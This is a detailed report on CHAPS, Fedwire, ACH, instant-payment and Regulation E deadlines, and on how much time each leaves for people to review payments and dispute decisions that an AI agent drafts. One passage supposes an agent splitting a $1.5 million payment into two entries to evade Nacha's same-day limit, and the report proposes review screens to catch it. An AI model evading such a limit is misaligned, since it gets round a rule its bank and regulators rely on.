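Standard Bank varies its cut-off with the amount. In an April 2024 version of its *Payment cut-off times*, sterling payment instructions must arrive by 15:00 GMT, or by 12:30 if the amount is above 5 million. The cut-off for dollar payments is 15:00 GMT, or 14:30 for larger amounts. In winter, 15:00 GMT is 10:00 a.m. in New York, nearly nine hours before Fedwire's customer cut-off.

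The bank needs part of the gap for its own work on the payment, and an intermediary may need another part. More than 35 institutions are direct participants in CHAPS, and several thousand others send payments through them, according to the Bank of England's *CHAPS* page. Neither Starling nor Standard Bank is on the page's list of direct participants, so each presumably relies on another bank with its own cut-off. If that bank stops taking payments at 16:30, an order that arrives at 14:59 leaves 91 minutes for preparation, approval and screening, and the reviewer cannot use the seventy minutes after that.

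The interval between the customer cut-off and the bank's release cut-off is the least time the bank allows itself to process a same-day payment. If an AI agent prepares a payment in one minute instead of the twenty a clerk needed, the sales department may want to shorten this interval by moving the customer cut-off from 15:00 to 15:20, and advertise the later time. Reviewers would then have no more time per payment than before, and more payments to check late in the day.

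A bank could also, like Standard Bank, set an earlier same-day cut-off for orders that need a blocking review. British rules require a receipt cut-off to fall towards the end of the business day, but an earlier same-day cut-off would not conflict with them as long as the bank did not also delay the legal time of receipt. For example, an order that arrives at 13:00 on Tuesday, after a 12:30 same-day cut-off, still counts as received on Tuesday. Because the bank has not promised to pay it that day, it has until Wednesday's release cut-off to release the payment.

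The bank has to tell customers clearly about such a cut-off, because many will rely on the same-day promise. HSBC Innovation Banking, for example, guarantees same-day CHAPS payment if the instruction arrives before its cut-off.

### A house purchase on a Friday

English solicitors commonly use CHAPS to complete house purchases. At completion, the buyer pays and the seller hands over the property, often on the day the buyer moves in. If the buyer's solicitor orders a £350,000 payment on Friday morning, the statutory deadline is the end of Monday. A bank that sends the money at 10:00 on Monday has complied with the law, but a buyer who planned to move in on Friday has had to wait over the weekend.

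Home sellers often need the money from the sale to buy their next home, so a delay at one bank affects people who have never dealt with it. In a hypothetical chain of three purchases that depend on one another, each contract treats money arriving after 14:00 as arriving on the next working day, as English sale contracts commonly do. Each solicitor needs 20 minutes to confirm receipt and order the next payment.

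| | Each bank takes 30 minutes | Each bank takes 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First payment (ordered at 11:30) arrives | 12:00 | 12:10 |
| Second payment arrives | 12:50 | 13:10 |
| Third payment arrives | 13:40 | 14:10 |

An extra ten minutes at each bank makes the third purchase late. The contract treats the delay as lasting until Monday, so the last buyer may owe compensation for that whole period even if the seller hands over the keys on Friday afternoon. All three banks settled their payments more than three hours before the CHAPS cut-off and more than a business day before the statutory deadline, so none would be liable to its customer for late execution under the Payment Services Regulations 2017.

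In a review queue that uses only the D+1 and 17:40 deadlines, all three payments would appear to have plenty of time. The bank also needs to find out what each payment is for. Since May 2025, the CHAPS manual has required direct participants to take reasonable steps to encourage customers to fill in a purpose code for property transactions. The agent could identify a property payment from this code or from the solicitor's message, and move the payment up the queue.

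The bank should not skip the review to save time, because a buyer may be sending most of their savings and a wrong account number would do far more harm than a ten-minute delay. The bank can avoid the delay by asking the solicitor to submit the order on Thursday, the day before the payment. A reviewer can then compare the account details that day, and on Friday morning the bank only has to confirm that nothing has changed.

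### What a US bank owes before it accepts a wire

European and British banks generally have to execute a payment order that meets the conditions in the customer's contract, whereas a US bank usually has to accept one only if it has agreed to. Under New York's version of Article 4A, the bank has no duty to act on an order before accepting it, unless the article or an express agreement requires it (New York State Senate's *Liability and Duty of Receiving Bank Regarding Unaccepted Payment Order*). Under the same section, the bank is not its customer's agent (Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-212*). Regulation J, a federal rule, applies Article 4A to transfers over Fedwire, so these rules are largely the same in every state.

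The payer's bank accepts an order by executing it, which happens when it releases the payment. The bank has therefore not accepted the order when the agent fills in the Fedwire message, or when the reviewer clicks "approve" if the message then goes to sanctions screening. The whole blocking review takes place before acceptance, when the bank's duties are lightest.

The bank still cannot take as long as it likes, because the default execution date is the day of receipt. For example, an American distributor might e-mail its bank at 4:20 p.m. on a Tuesday to ask for a $500,000 wire. The account holds enough money, but at 6:45 p.m. the payment is still waiting for a reviewer. Under Article 4A, the result depends on what the bank does next and whether it had expressly agreed to execute such orders.

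| What the bank does | What it owes if it had not agreed to execute | What it owes if it had agreed to execute |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the order on Tuesday | Nothing | The customer's expenses and lost interest |
| Neither sends nor rejects it | Interest, if the account pays none | The customer's expenses and lost interest |
| Sends it on Wednesday | Interest for one day | Interest for one day |

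The bank can reject the order just by notifying the customer, including by telephone or e-mail. Article 4A sets no fixed hour by which the payer's bank must do so. An order the bank never accepts lapses at the close of the fifth business day after the execution date, in this case the following Tuesday. If the bank does not notify the customer and the customer's account earns no interest, the bank may owe interest until the customer learns that the wire did not go out or the order lapses.

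By sending the wire on Wednesday, the bank accepts the order, and Article 4A requires a bank that accepts an order to execute it on the execution date. That date has passed, so the bank has breached the statute even if its contract with the distributor contains no promise about timing. The bank owes interest for the day's delay, about $56 at an annual rate of 4%, and cannot exclude this liability by contract.

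The contrast with D+1 holds only in part. A US bank that rejects the order before accepting it is liable only for breaking an express promise in the contract. But if the bank holds the order overnight and then sends it, it breaches the statute, as a late bank in Europe would.

The customer usually bears larger losses. If the distributor loses a discount or a whole contract because the wire was a day late, it can recover that loss only if the bank agreed in writing to cover it. The bank therefore has less financial reason to hire more reviewers, although a corporate customer that loses a deal may well move its accounts to another bank.

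Because US banks are free to refuse payment orders, a US bank can state in its wire agreement that an employee must approve every payment an agent prepares. The agreement can also state that the bank will reject any order not approved by 6:15 p.m. and notify the customer at once. The customer knows on Tuesday evening that the money has not moved and can try another bank or warn the supplier. A similar clause in Europe would conflict with the duty to execute.

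A bank cannot make human approval a condition of accepting an incoming Fedwire payment. When the payment arrives, the payee's bank has received the money, which counts as acceptance, so it can no longer reject the order. The bank normally owes the money to the payee the same day. If an agent flags the payment as odd, a reviewer can investigate, but only after the bank has accepted it.

### Longer opening hours

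Both central banks plan to open their systems for longer. The Bank of England's February policy statement, *Extending RTGS and CHAPS settlement hours* (2026), moves the start of CHAPS settlement from 06:00 to 01:30 in September 2027, subject to final confirmation of the timetable with participants. Banks may choose whether to send payments before 06:00, but all will receive them from 01:30. The targets for 12:00, 15:00 and 17:00 stay the same.

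This starts the day four and a half hours earlier but does not extend the end. A payment that a reviewer approves at 17:45 will still miss the 17:40 cut-off, although it could then settle at 01:30 instead of 06:00 if the bank has chosen to send early. Few customers will notice the difference, because their offices and often their suppliers' banks are closed at that hour. The Bank of England expected the early window to carry payments that are not time-critical, as it said in the consultation that led to the decision, *Proposal to extend RT2 and CHAPS settlement hours (phase 1)* (2025).

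The Bank of England had also asked about a later limit for emergency evening extensions. Of the respondents, 38% said they would benefit and 28% said they would not, while many questioned whether the benefits justified the cost of new systems and staffing. The Bank left the 20:00 limit unchanged.

For some banks, the early start will shorten the time for review. If a bank submits a payment with a future date and no settlement time, CHAPS will settle it at 01:30 on that date, provided the bank has sufficient funds, even if the bank has chosen not to send payments early. If an agent submits such payments in the evening, a reviewer who arrives at 05:00 can currently check them before CHAPS opens, but from September 2027 they will already have settled. To keep time for review, the bank will have to set an earliest settlement time for each payment or hold the payments in its own system until someone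 has approved them.

Opening earlier might also spread reviewers' work more evenly. In 2023, T2, the euro area's counterpart to CHAPS, began settling payments at 02:30, and roughly 20% of daily payments moved into the new early hours. The average number of payments between 07:00 and 08:00 fell from 102,000 in the third quarter of 2022 to about 50,000 two years later. But these figures don't measure when reviewers checked the payments. If reviewers had already approved most of them the day before, the earlier opening made them settle sooner without giving anyone more time to check them.

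The Federal Reserve Board plans to open Fedwire on Sundays and weekday holidays in 2028 or 2029 and keep the daily timetable the same. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service Resource Center* confirms that use of the new days will be voluntary. A wire that misses the Friday cut-off could then go out a day earlier than it does now if the bank has people working to release it, but it would still miss a Friday deadline.

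Staffing was one of the main objections to the Federal Reserve Board's original plan to keep Fedwire open every day of the year. The Board received 145 letters on the plan. Most of the large banks that wrote supported it, while most small and midsize banks opposed it, citing staffing and competition from large banks among their reasons. The ICBA, which represents community banks, had already asked for more time to study the effects on staffing and fraud management (ICBA's *Request for 90-Day Comment Extension on Expanding Fedwire* (2024)).

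In May 2026, the Bank of England consulted on similar steps. It proposed opening CHAPS on Sundays and certain bank holidays from 2029 at the earliest, and settling payments for 22 hours a day from 2031 at the earliest (Bank of England's *Extending RTGS and CHAPS settlement hours* (2026)). It warned that banks might rely on more automation and fewer staff during the added hours, which could make disruptions more likely and more serious. An AI agent that prepares payments at 03:00 with no reviewer on duty would be an example of this. But a bank can restrict the payments it sends before 06:00 to certain channels, customers or purposes, so it could release only those that someone approved the evening before and hold the agent's new payments until reviewers arrive.

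Opening CHAPS on more days could bring some statutory deadlines forward. British payment law defines a business day as one on which the bank is open for business as required for executing the payment. If a bank starts executing customers' CHAPS payments on Sundays, a payment ordered on Friday might be due by the end of Sunday instead of Monday. The bank would then need reviewers on Sundays just to keep up with its existing work.

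Reviewers would benefit most from a later evening cut-off. The Federal Reserve Board moved Fedwire's customer cut-off from 6:00 p.m. to 6:45 p.m., which gave every bank 45 more minutes on the same business day, when many reviewers were probably still at work. One option in the current British proposals, a 22-hour day, would have a similar effect. CHAPS could close at 23:00 and reopen at 01:00, so a payment that a reviewer approved at 19:00 could still settle that day.

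The Bank of England prefers to close CHAPS at 18:00 and reopen it at 20:00 with the next day's date, partly because staffing would be easier. A payment due by the end of Tuesday could then settle at 20:30 on Tuesday but carry Wednesday's date. The Bank is working with the FCA to determine whether this model is consistent with the Payment Services Regulations.

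## ACH batch windows and instant payments

Fedwire and CHAPS settle payments one by one, so a reviewer can hold a doubtful payment without delaying any others. ACH carries payments in files that can contain thousands of entries. If a bank approves each file as a whole, holding one doubtful entry delays the whole file. Instant payments in the EU leave no time for human review once the payment order arrives.

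### How an ACH file reaches the payees

Suppose an employer in Ohio pays 1,200 people through ACH.

1. The employer e-mails its bank a spreadsheet of salaries.
2. The bank's AI agent turns the spreadsheet into an ACH file with one entry per employee, and a reviewer approves the file.
3. The bank sends the file to one of two ACH operators: FedACH, which the Federal Reserve Banks run, or the Electronic Payments Network (EPN), which The Clearing House, a private company, runs.
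4. The operator sorts the entries by receiving bank. It delivers those for its own customers and passes the rest to the other operator.
5. At a fixed time, the money moves between the banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve.
6. The receiving banks make the money available to the employees.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Modifications to the Federal Reserve Banks' National Settlement Service* (2019) explains that the two operators set these times themselves. Nacha's rules determine how soon the receiving bank must let the payee withdraw the money. The deadlines below come from the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedACH Processing Schedule*, and the same-day withdrawal times come from Nacha's *ACH Schedules and Funds Availability* (2021).

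| FedACH has the whole file by (Eastern Time) | Settlement (Eastern Time) | Payee can withdraw by (receiving bank's local time) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | 1:00 p.m. the same day | 1:30 p.m. |
| 2:45 p.m. | 5:00 p.m. the same day | 5:00 p.m. |
| 4:45 p.m. | 6:00 p.m. the same day | End of the bank's processing day |
| 2:15 a.m. (last overnight deadline) | 8:30 a.m. | 9:00 a.m. |

Since 18 September 2026, the 9:00 a.m. rule has covered all entries that are not same-day, according to Nacha's *Minor Topics Rule Change*, with an exception for some banks in distant time zones such as Guam's. Before then, the rule covered only entries that the receiving bank had by 5:00 p.m. on the previous banking day.

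EPN has the same three daytime deadlines for entries that go to FedACH's customers. For entries that stay within EPN, The Clearing House's *EPN Operations Processing Schedule* allows 30 minutes more, until 11:00 a.m., 3:15 p.m. and 5:15 p.m. A payroll usually goes to banks on both networks, so a bank would have to split the file to use the extra half-hour. Giving reviewers the earlier deadline is simpler.

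FedACH must receive the whole file by the deadline. If a large file takes four minutes to transmit, the bank has to start sending it by 4:41 p.m. to meet a 4:45 p.m. deadline. Many banks also set earlier cut-offs than the operator does. In Lead Bank's *Processing windows*, the cut-off for the first same-day window is 9:00 a.m. Central Time, half an hour before FedACH's, and the bank does not try to include late submissions. According to Cross River's *Time windows*, the bank sends its file at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time for the 10:30 deadline. At either bank, an approval at 10:10 a.m. Eastern Time would come too late for the first window.

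Fedwire rejects a late customer payment, but an ACH operator processes a late same-day entry for settlement on the next banking day. The bank may therefore get no error message. Unless its own software compares the settlement date with the one the customer requested, the bank may first learn of the delay from an employee's complaint.

### The same-day limit

An ACH entry can settle on the same day only if it is for $1 million or less. In April 2026, Nacha's voting members approved raising this limit to $10 million, effective 17 September 2027 (Nacha (2026)). International entries remain ineligible for same-day settlement. According to Nacha's *Increasing the Same Day ACH Dollar Limit to $10 Million*, the change matches recent increases at the two US instant payment systems, by RTP in June 2025 and FedNow in November 2025.

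The increase means reviewers can face same-day deadlines for larger payments. Today, if a company orders a $3 million supplier payment at 3:00 p.m., ACH cannot settle it before the next banking day, so a reviewer can check it that evening. From September 2027, the company will be able to request settlement at 6:00 p.m. the same day, which would leave the reviewer less than 1 hour and 45 minutes to check a payment that deserves more care than most. Nacha estimates that $7–8 trillion of payments a year could become eligible.

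Until then, an agent might split a payment to get around the limit. If a customer wants $1.5 million to arrive today, the agent could send two entries of $750,000, each of which would look normal to a reviewer who saw it alone. Nacha's enforcement panel deals with attempts to evade the limit, so the review screen should group same-day entries from one customer to the same payee.

### One doubtful entry in a payroll

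The employer in Ohio sends its spreadsheet at 4:00 p.m. on Thursday for payday on Friday. In the file the agent builds, one warehouse worker is due $24,000 instead of the usual $2,400. The amount could include a bonus, or the agent could have misread a decimal point. The spreadsheet doesn't show which, and the payroll manager has gone home.

If the bank can approve only the whole file, it has to wait for her answer.

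- The overnight deadline passes at 2:15 a.m. on Friday, so the employees do not have their wages at 9:00 a.m.
- If she answers by mid-morning, the bank can still use the 10:30 a.m. deadline, and the wages settle at 1:00 p.m.
- If she answers at 5:00 p.m., the last same-day deadline has passed. The wages settle at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, and 1,199 people have waited all weekend because of someone else's entry.

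A file that misses the overnight deadline settles 4.5 hours later and incurs a same-day fee. A file that just misses Friday's 4:45 p.m. deadline settles 62.5 hours later than one that just meets it. The bank can send the corrected file any time before Monday's early-morning deadline without changing when the employees are paid, so calling in reviewers on Saturday would not help the employees.

This problem is more common in larger files. Suppose each entry has a 1 in 2,000 chance, independently of the others, of raising a question that the bank cannot answer from its own records. The chance that a file of *n* entries contains at least one such entry is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, which is about 2.5% for 50 entries and about 45% for 1,200. A bank that tested whole-file approval only on small employers would badly underestimate how often it would delay a large employer's payroll.

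The bank can avoid the delay by removing the doubtful entry and sending the other 1,199 on Thursday evening. If the payroll manager confirms the amount by Friday afternoon, that entry can go in a same-day file and still arrive on payday. If she says it should have been $2,400, nobody has to recover $21,600 from the worker.

Removing an entry changes the file's entry count and totals, and the amount the bank takes from the employer's account. The bank's software should recalculate these figures and check that the other 1,199 entries are identical to those the reviewer approved. If the agent instead rebuilds the file from the spreadsheet, it could introduce a new error after the approval. The bank's agreement with the employer should also say that the bank may send part of a file, because an employer might prefer to correct the whole payroll itself.

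The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedACH Risk Origination Monitoring Service*, which banks already use, lets a bank cap what its customers send and holds any whole batch that exceeds a cap until the bank releases or rejects it. The bank can choose to have held batches released automatically before the last same-day deadline. This helps payroll arrive on time, but a batch goes out even if no reviewer gets to it, so the hold is then not a blocking review. The service also has an end-of-day default to release or reject held batches, which the Federal Reserve Banks' *Risk Monitoring Handbook* reserves for extraordinary circumstances.

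### Incoming ACH credits

An agent at the receiving bank might check incoming credits for signs of fraud. FedACH aims to deliver entries for the first same-day window at noon Eastern Time, and the bank must let the payee withdraw the money by 1:30 p.m. local time. A reviewer at a New York bank therefore has at most 90 minutes to check what the agent flagged, while one in Los Angeles has four and a half hours. In the second window, a New York bank has one hour.

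The bank may take longer if it reasonably suspects that the payment was unauthorised or that someone obtained it under false pretences, for example by posing as a supplier. Under rules in force since October 2024, set out in Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, a bank can delay a credit if its fraud detection has flagged it, but not because it has yet to screen it. An agent's warning about a particular credit could be such a flag, but a policy of holding every credit until a person has checked the agent's work would not give the bank grounds for delay.

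A bank that uses the exception must take reasonable steps to notify the originating bank promptly. It then either returns the money or posts it late, within the limit set by Regulation CC, a federal rule on the availability of deposits (Nacha's *Invoking the Exemption from the Funds Availability Requirement* (2024)). If the bank receives a credit on Friday, Regulation CC generally requires it to make the money available by Monday. A return for suspected fraud must reach the originating bank by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement, which is Tuesday in this example. The reviewer should plan to decide on Monday, because waiting until Tuesday could make the bank late in paying a legitimate payee.

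Some receiving banks told Nacha that they might delay many same-day credits, including tiny test payments, because they have so little time to monitor them. Nacha replied that a bank with a sensible risk tolerance would be unlikely to flag many entries of trivial value. This addresses the concern about test payments, but not the problem a bank would face if its agent flagged two hundred salary payments at 12:15 p.m. The bank could lawfully hold the payments it had reason to suspect, but it would still need enough people to clear them by the next business day.

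Nacha's 2026 fraud-monitoring rules require monitoring but not human approval. The first phase took effect on 20 March for all originating banks, the largest businesses and service providers that originate payments, and receiving banks with more than 10 million incoming entries in 2023. The second phase extended the rules to the remaining receiving banks, businesses and service providers. It was due to take effect on 19 June, but Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* gives 22 June as the practical date because of a federal holiday.

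Each of these organisations must have risk-based procedures that are reasonably intended to identify entries made through fraud, and must review them at least once a year. They do not have to screen every entry or finish monitoring before processing, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, although Nacha notes that earlier monitoring gives the best chance of preventing fraud. A bank could comply by having software monitor all entries and people check only the riskiest, but it could not decide that its risks are too low to need monitoring. The originating bank may stop a single flagged transaction, which is consistent with removing that entry and sending the rest.

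### Ten seconds in the EU

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/886, requires the payee's bank to make the money from an instant euro transfer available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour on any day of the year. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send such transfers since October 2025, and those in other member states must do so from July 2027.

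The ten seconds must cover the checks by the payer's bank, the messages between the banks and the credit to the payee. If the payer's bank has not received confirmation by then that the money has arrived, it must immediately restore the payer's account.

Sanctions screening would often break this limit if an analyst looked at each possible match, as happens with other payments. The regulation therefore requires each bank to check its own customers against the EU's lists of people and firms whose assets are frozen, at least once every calendar day and immediately after any change to the lists. Neither bank may repeat this check on the payer or payee during the transfer. An analyst can therefore spend an hour deciding whether a customer is the person on the list without delaying any payment. This rule does not cover other sanctions, such as purely national or American ones, so a bank that must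 comply with those may still need to screen instant payments automatically.

The regulation requires a bank to accept instant payment orders through every channel the same customer can use to order ordinary transfers. If the bank treats an e-mail as a payment order and has an agent read it, a customer can request an instant payment by e-mail, and the ten-second limit has probably started before the agent opens the message.

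For paper orders, the ten seconds start when the bank enters the details into its system, which it must do as soon as possible. When a company submits many instant payments as one package, the ten seconds start separately for each payment when the bank unpacks it. The bank must start unpacking immediately, so it cannot keep a payroll package closed while someone reviews it. An order for a future time leaves room for review, because the ten seconds start only at the agreed time.

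A bank can refuse an instant payment that does not meet the conditions in its contract or that looks fraudulent, but it cannot hold the order while an employee decides. The agreed Payment Services Regulation, which still awaits formal adoption, will also require the bank to notify the payer of a refusal within ten seconds, so software will have to choose the reason and send the notice. An employee can call the customer afterwards, and if the payment is genuine, the customer can place a new order.

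### FedNow and RTP

The two US systems are FedNow, which the Federal Reserve Banks run, and RTP, which The Clearing House owns. Their rules also require a payment to complete in seconds. Descriptions of the systems commonly give the overall limit as 20 seconds for FedNow and 15 for RTP. These limits apply only to the exchange of messages between banks, so they do not cover the time between a customer's order and the sending bank's release of its payment message.

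An American bank can therefore review a business customer's order before sending it, unless the bank has promised to send it at once. Under Article 4A, the default execution date is still the day of receipt, as it is for a wire. The bank has to hold the order in its own system, because it may not normally send FedNow a payment for a later day. A customer may also receive a request for payment, which is an electronic bill sent through FedNow. Once the customer accepts it, the Reserve Banks' guidelines recommend that the customer's bank send the money immediately or by the date in the request. A bank that wants to review such a payment should do so before the customer accepts.

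The receiving bank has much less freedom, because Regulation J requires it to make the money available immediately after accepting a FedNow payment. The official commentary in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022) gives the example of a bank that accepts a payment at 10:00 a.m. but doesn't make it available to the payee until 5:00 p.m., which breaks this rule even though it complies with Regulation CC. Only a Federal Reserve Bank can enforce the rule, so the payee cannot bring a claim under it.

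FedNow offers one way to involve a person. The receiving bank can respond "accept without posting", which lets the payment settle between the banks while the receiving bank investigates. Despite the name, the bank has not yet legally accepted the payment, so it does not have to credit the payee immediately. It may ask for the extra time only if it has reasonable cause to believe that the payee is not entitled or permitted to receive the money, for example because of US sanctions.

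Suppose an agent notices at 9:00 p.m. on Friday that the payee of an incoming payment seems to match a name on a sanctions list.

1. The bank's software responds "accept without posting" within the few seconds that FedNow reserves for the receiving bank.
2. An analyst compares dates of birth, addresses and other details over the weekend or on Monday.
3. By midnight Eastern Time on Monday, the next standard business day, the bank must report that it has accepted, rejected or blocked the payment. If it is still investigating, it must report the payment as pending.

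The analyst has 75 hours here, compared with 39 for a payment that arrives at 9:00 a.m. on a Monday. The list of response times in the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) gives no final date for a pending investigation, so the option gives a bank with real doubts about a payee plenty of time. It would not cover a bank that used it for every payment above $50,000 so that someone could check the agent's assessment.

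### Faster Payments in the UK

Britain's Faster Payments system carries payments of up to £1 million at any time of day, and the money usually arrives within seconds. The law gives the sending bank until the end of the next business day (D+1), or longer if it can use the extension for suspected fraud, and no British statute sets a ten-second limit. Once the bank releases the payment, the system's own rules require quick processing.

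A British bank can therefore keep a blocking review for payments that its agent prepares, even if they go through an instant system. If the manufacturer's £400,000 order arrives at 14:10 on Tuesday and the bank has not promised to send it sooner, a reviewer can approve it as late as Wednesday evening, after CHAPS has closed. If the same order were for an instant euro transfer from a bank in Dublin, the money would have to arrive within ten seconds of the bank receiving the order.

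Customers who pay a deposit in a letting agent's office expect the money to arrive before they leave, and a bank that advertises immediate payment will have trouble justifying a wait of several hours for human review. The bank could limit this review to payments its AI agent prepares and tell customers about the delay before they choose that service.

### Review before the order or after the payment

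An EU bank can still have an employee check an instant payment before the customer orders it. For example, the bank's contract could treat the customer's e-mail as a request to prepare a payment. The agent drafts the payment, a reviewer compares the draft with the e-mail, and the customer then confirms it in the banking app. The confirmation is the payment order, so the ten-second limit starts then. Both the contract and the app's confirmation screen have to make this clear, because a customer who reasonably thinks the e-mail was the order could argue that the bank is late. The bank should also get legal advice on whether this arrangement meets its duty to offer instant payments through the same channels as ordinary ones.

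When the agent sends payments without first drafting them for review, people can decide in advance how much it may send and to whom. The EU regulation entitles customers to set a maximum for instant transfers, per payment or per day. FedNow allows payments of up to $10 million, but a bank's limit is $100,000 unless the bank raises it. A bank should probably set much lower limits for an agent and have an employee approve each new payee before the agent can pay them.

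Those limits also determine how often someone needs to check the payments afterwards. If an agent can send up to €20,000 an hour and a reviewer looks at its payments every three hours, as much as €60,000 could go to the wrong accounts before anyone notices. Checking every hour would reduce that to €20,000, and so would lowering the limit to about €6,700 an hour.

A bank that finds an error after a payment has gone out still has to recover the money. With ACH, it can send a reversal, which may settle the same day, according to the Federal Reserve Banks' *Same Day ACH Frequently Asked Questions*. With FedNow, the sending bank has to ask the receiving bank to return the payment. It should ask within 60 days, unless it is reporting fraud, and the receiving bank should respond by midnight Eastern Time on the next standard business day. The receiving bank may reply only that the request is pending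 and then take up to ten business days to give a final answer, and the payee may spend the money in the meantime.

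## Deadlines for disputed transactions and credit decisions in the United States

US law gives a bank at least ten business days to decide a dispute about an electronic transfer, and 30 days to answer a credit application. An employee therefore has time to check nearly everything an AI agent drafts for these decisions before the customer sees it. Banks and payment firms have still missed the dispute deadlines on a large scale, and one bank replaced investigation with an automated filter when it had a backlog of claims.

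### When the time for a dispute starts

Suppose a customer of a bank in Ohio calls on Monday 2 March 2026 to say she did not make a $1,800 transfer from her account. The bank's AI agent collects the records and drafts a decision, and an employee must approve the draft before the bank acts on it.

Regulation E sets the deadlines in *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes with its official commentary. The time starts when the bank receives an oral or written notice of error. The notice must let the bank identify the customer and her account, and indicate why she believes there is an error. It must generally arrive within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows the transfer.

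A phone call is enough to dispute a transaction. The bank may ask for a signed statement, but it can't wait for one before starting or finishing the investigation.

If an agent also sorts incoming messages, a sorting mistake can reduce the time left before the deadline. A customer who writes "I never made this payment" has reported an error, but one who asks "did my gas payment go through?" has not. If the agent files the first message as a general question and an employee notices the mistake four business days later, the bank has six business days left.

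A bank may require customers to report errors to one phone number or address if it has disclosed this and has reasonable procedures for redirecting customers who use another channel. If an AI agent replies "I'll look into it" in a chat window without giving the right number, the bank would find it hard to argue that its deadline had not started to run.

Regulation E's error-resolution procedures don't apply when the bank discovers and corrects an error itself. If the agent spots a duplicate withdrawal before the customer does, the reviewer has no Regulation E deadline unless the customer calls to report it.

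### Ten business days, or 45 days with provisional credit

The bank must investigate promptly and decide within ten business days of receiving the notice. For the call on 2 March, the tenth business day is Monday 16 March. The bank then has one business day to correct any error and three business days to report the result. If the reviewer confirms an error on 16 March, the refund is due by 17 March and the report by 19 March. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, requires the report within the same ten business days, so a cautious bank would send it on 16 March.

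A bank that can't finish its investigation in ten business days may take up to 45 calendar days from the notice, in this case until 16 April. In return, it must credit the disputed amount to the customer's account by 16 March, tell her the amount and date within two business days, and let her use the money in the meantime.

Some transfers have longer periods. The dates below are for a notice received on 2 March 2026.

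| Disputed transfer | Decide or give provisional credit by | Decide by, after provisional credit |
|---|---|---|
| Most transfers and cash withdrawals within the US | 16 March | 16 April |
| Debit card purchase at a merchant's terminal | 16 March | 31 May |
| Transfer started outside the US | 16 March | 31 May |
| Transfer within 30 days after the first deposit to a new account | 30 March | 31 May |

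The bank gets more time to pay the provisional credit only for new accounts, where it has 20 business days instead of ten. The 90-day period in the last column doesn't extend that deadline.

The 45-day limit applies to a withdrawal from a cash machine inside a shop, because it is not a purchase at a merchant's terminal. If the agent classified the withdrawal as a purchase, the reviewer's screen would show a deadline of 31 May, when the bank had to decide by 16 April. Even if 31 May were the correct deadline, a review team that works Monday to Friday would have to finish by 29 May, because 31 May is a Sunday and § 1005.11 does not move weekend deadlines to Monday.

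A bank can use the 45 days without paying provisional credit if it requires the customer to confirm a phone call in writing and doesn't receive her confirmation within ten business days. It must tell her about the requirement during the call and give her the address. Without the confirmation, the bank still has to investigate and meet the other deadlines.

### What the extra time costs

If the bank provisionally credits the customer for the $1,800 transfer, the reviewer has another 31 days. The credit must cover the full amount, including any interest due on the account. The bank may hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes that the transfer was unauthorised and it has met the conditions for making the customer bear part of the loss.

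At an interest rate of 4%, lending the customer $1,800 for 31 days costs the bank about $6. The bank loses more if it concludes that there was no error and cannot get its money back. When it takes back the credit, it must notify the customer and, for five business days, honour her cheques and preauthorised payments without charging her for any resulting overdraft. Alternatively, it can give her five business days' notice before taking the money. If she has already spent it or closed the account, the bank may bear the loss. FinTech Futures' *CFPB Field Hearing* describes this as a bigger problem with prepaid cards, because the customer usually has no other account the bank could recover the money from.

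If the bank rejects 40% of such claims and fails to recover the credit in a tenth of those cases, it would lose an average of $72 per $1,800 claim, so paying a reviewer for an extra half-hour before 16 March would probably be worthwhile. For a $60 claim, the average loss would be only $2.40, and the bank would do better to pay the credit and review the claim later.

The bank could also refund the $60 permanently. Regulation E requires a bank to investigate before rejecting a claim, but not before making a final correction in the customer's favour. A bank could therefore let the agent pay small claims by itself, up to a limit, and reserve the blocking review for rejections.

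A bank that rejects a claim must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer of the right to ask for the documents behind them. When the disputed transfer went to a third party with which the bank has no agreement, the bank need only review its own records. But it must look beyond the payment instruction if other records could help resolve the claim, such as the account's recent history or the distance between the transaction and the customer's home. Collecting these records is the slow part of the job for a person and suits an agent well, leaving the reviewer more time to judge whether the records support the conclusion.

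### Next-day refunds in the UK and the EU

Under PSD2 and the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payer's bank in Europe or Britain must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. A bank in Leeds would owe the customer her refund by Tuesday 3 March, nine business days before an American bank has to decide or pay a provisional credit.

The bank can withhold the refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the relevant authority. A backlog of unread cases does not justify withholding a refund or delaying a payment. Most of the investigation therefore has to happen after the refund. A review that must finish before the bank acts would have to take place within about a day, whereas an American bank could schedule it for the following week.

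### When investigation stopped or ran late

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits for 12 states. Until September 2020, employees who investigated a disputed transaction could compare its location with the cardholder's home, watch ATM footage, or call the cardholder. After claims surged that summer, the bank introduced an automated fraud filter with three indicators, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). If a claim met any of them, the bank decided that there had been no error and froze the cardholder's account, without looking at anything else.

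Between 28 September 2020 and 8 June 2021, the bank wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims this way. Some cardholders lost access to their benefits for months, and some faced eviction or had their cars repossessed. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims it had already paid, and took the money back.

In an internal presentation from September 2020, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would require a detailed review of individual accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable." A rough calculation casts doubt on this. If each of the 188,000 claims had taken an hour, about 150 people working 35 hours a week could have reviewed them over those 36 weeks. The bank would have needed more people than that, because it also had valid rejections to check and the claims did not arrive evenly. The team would still have been manageable for a bank with $2.5 trillion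 in assets, though hiring and training it within weeks during a pandemic would have been difficult.

The CFPB also found that in some California cases the bank had missed the ten-business-day, 45-day and 90-day limits, and it objected to delays before those limits began to run. From May to July 2020, cardholders waited nearly two hours on average to reach the only team that could accept a claim by phone. The CFPB treated the obstacles to reporting as an unfair practice. A bank therefore can't protect its reviewers from a surge in claims by making errors harder to report.

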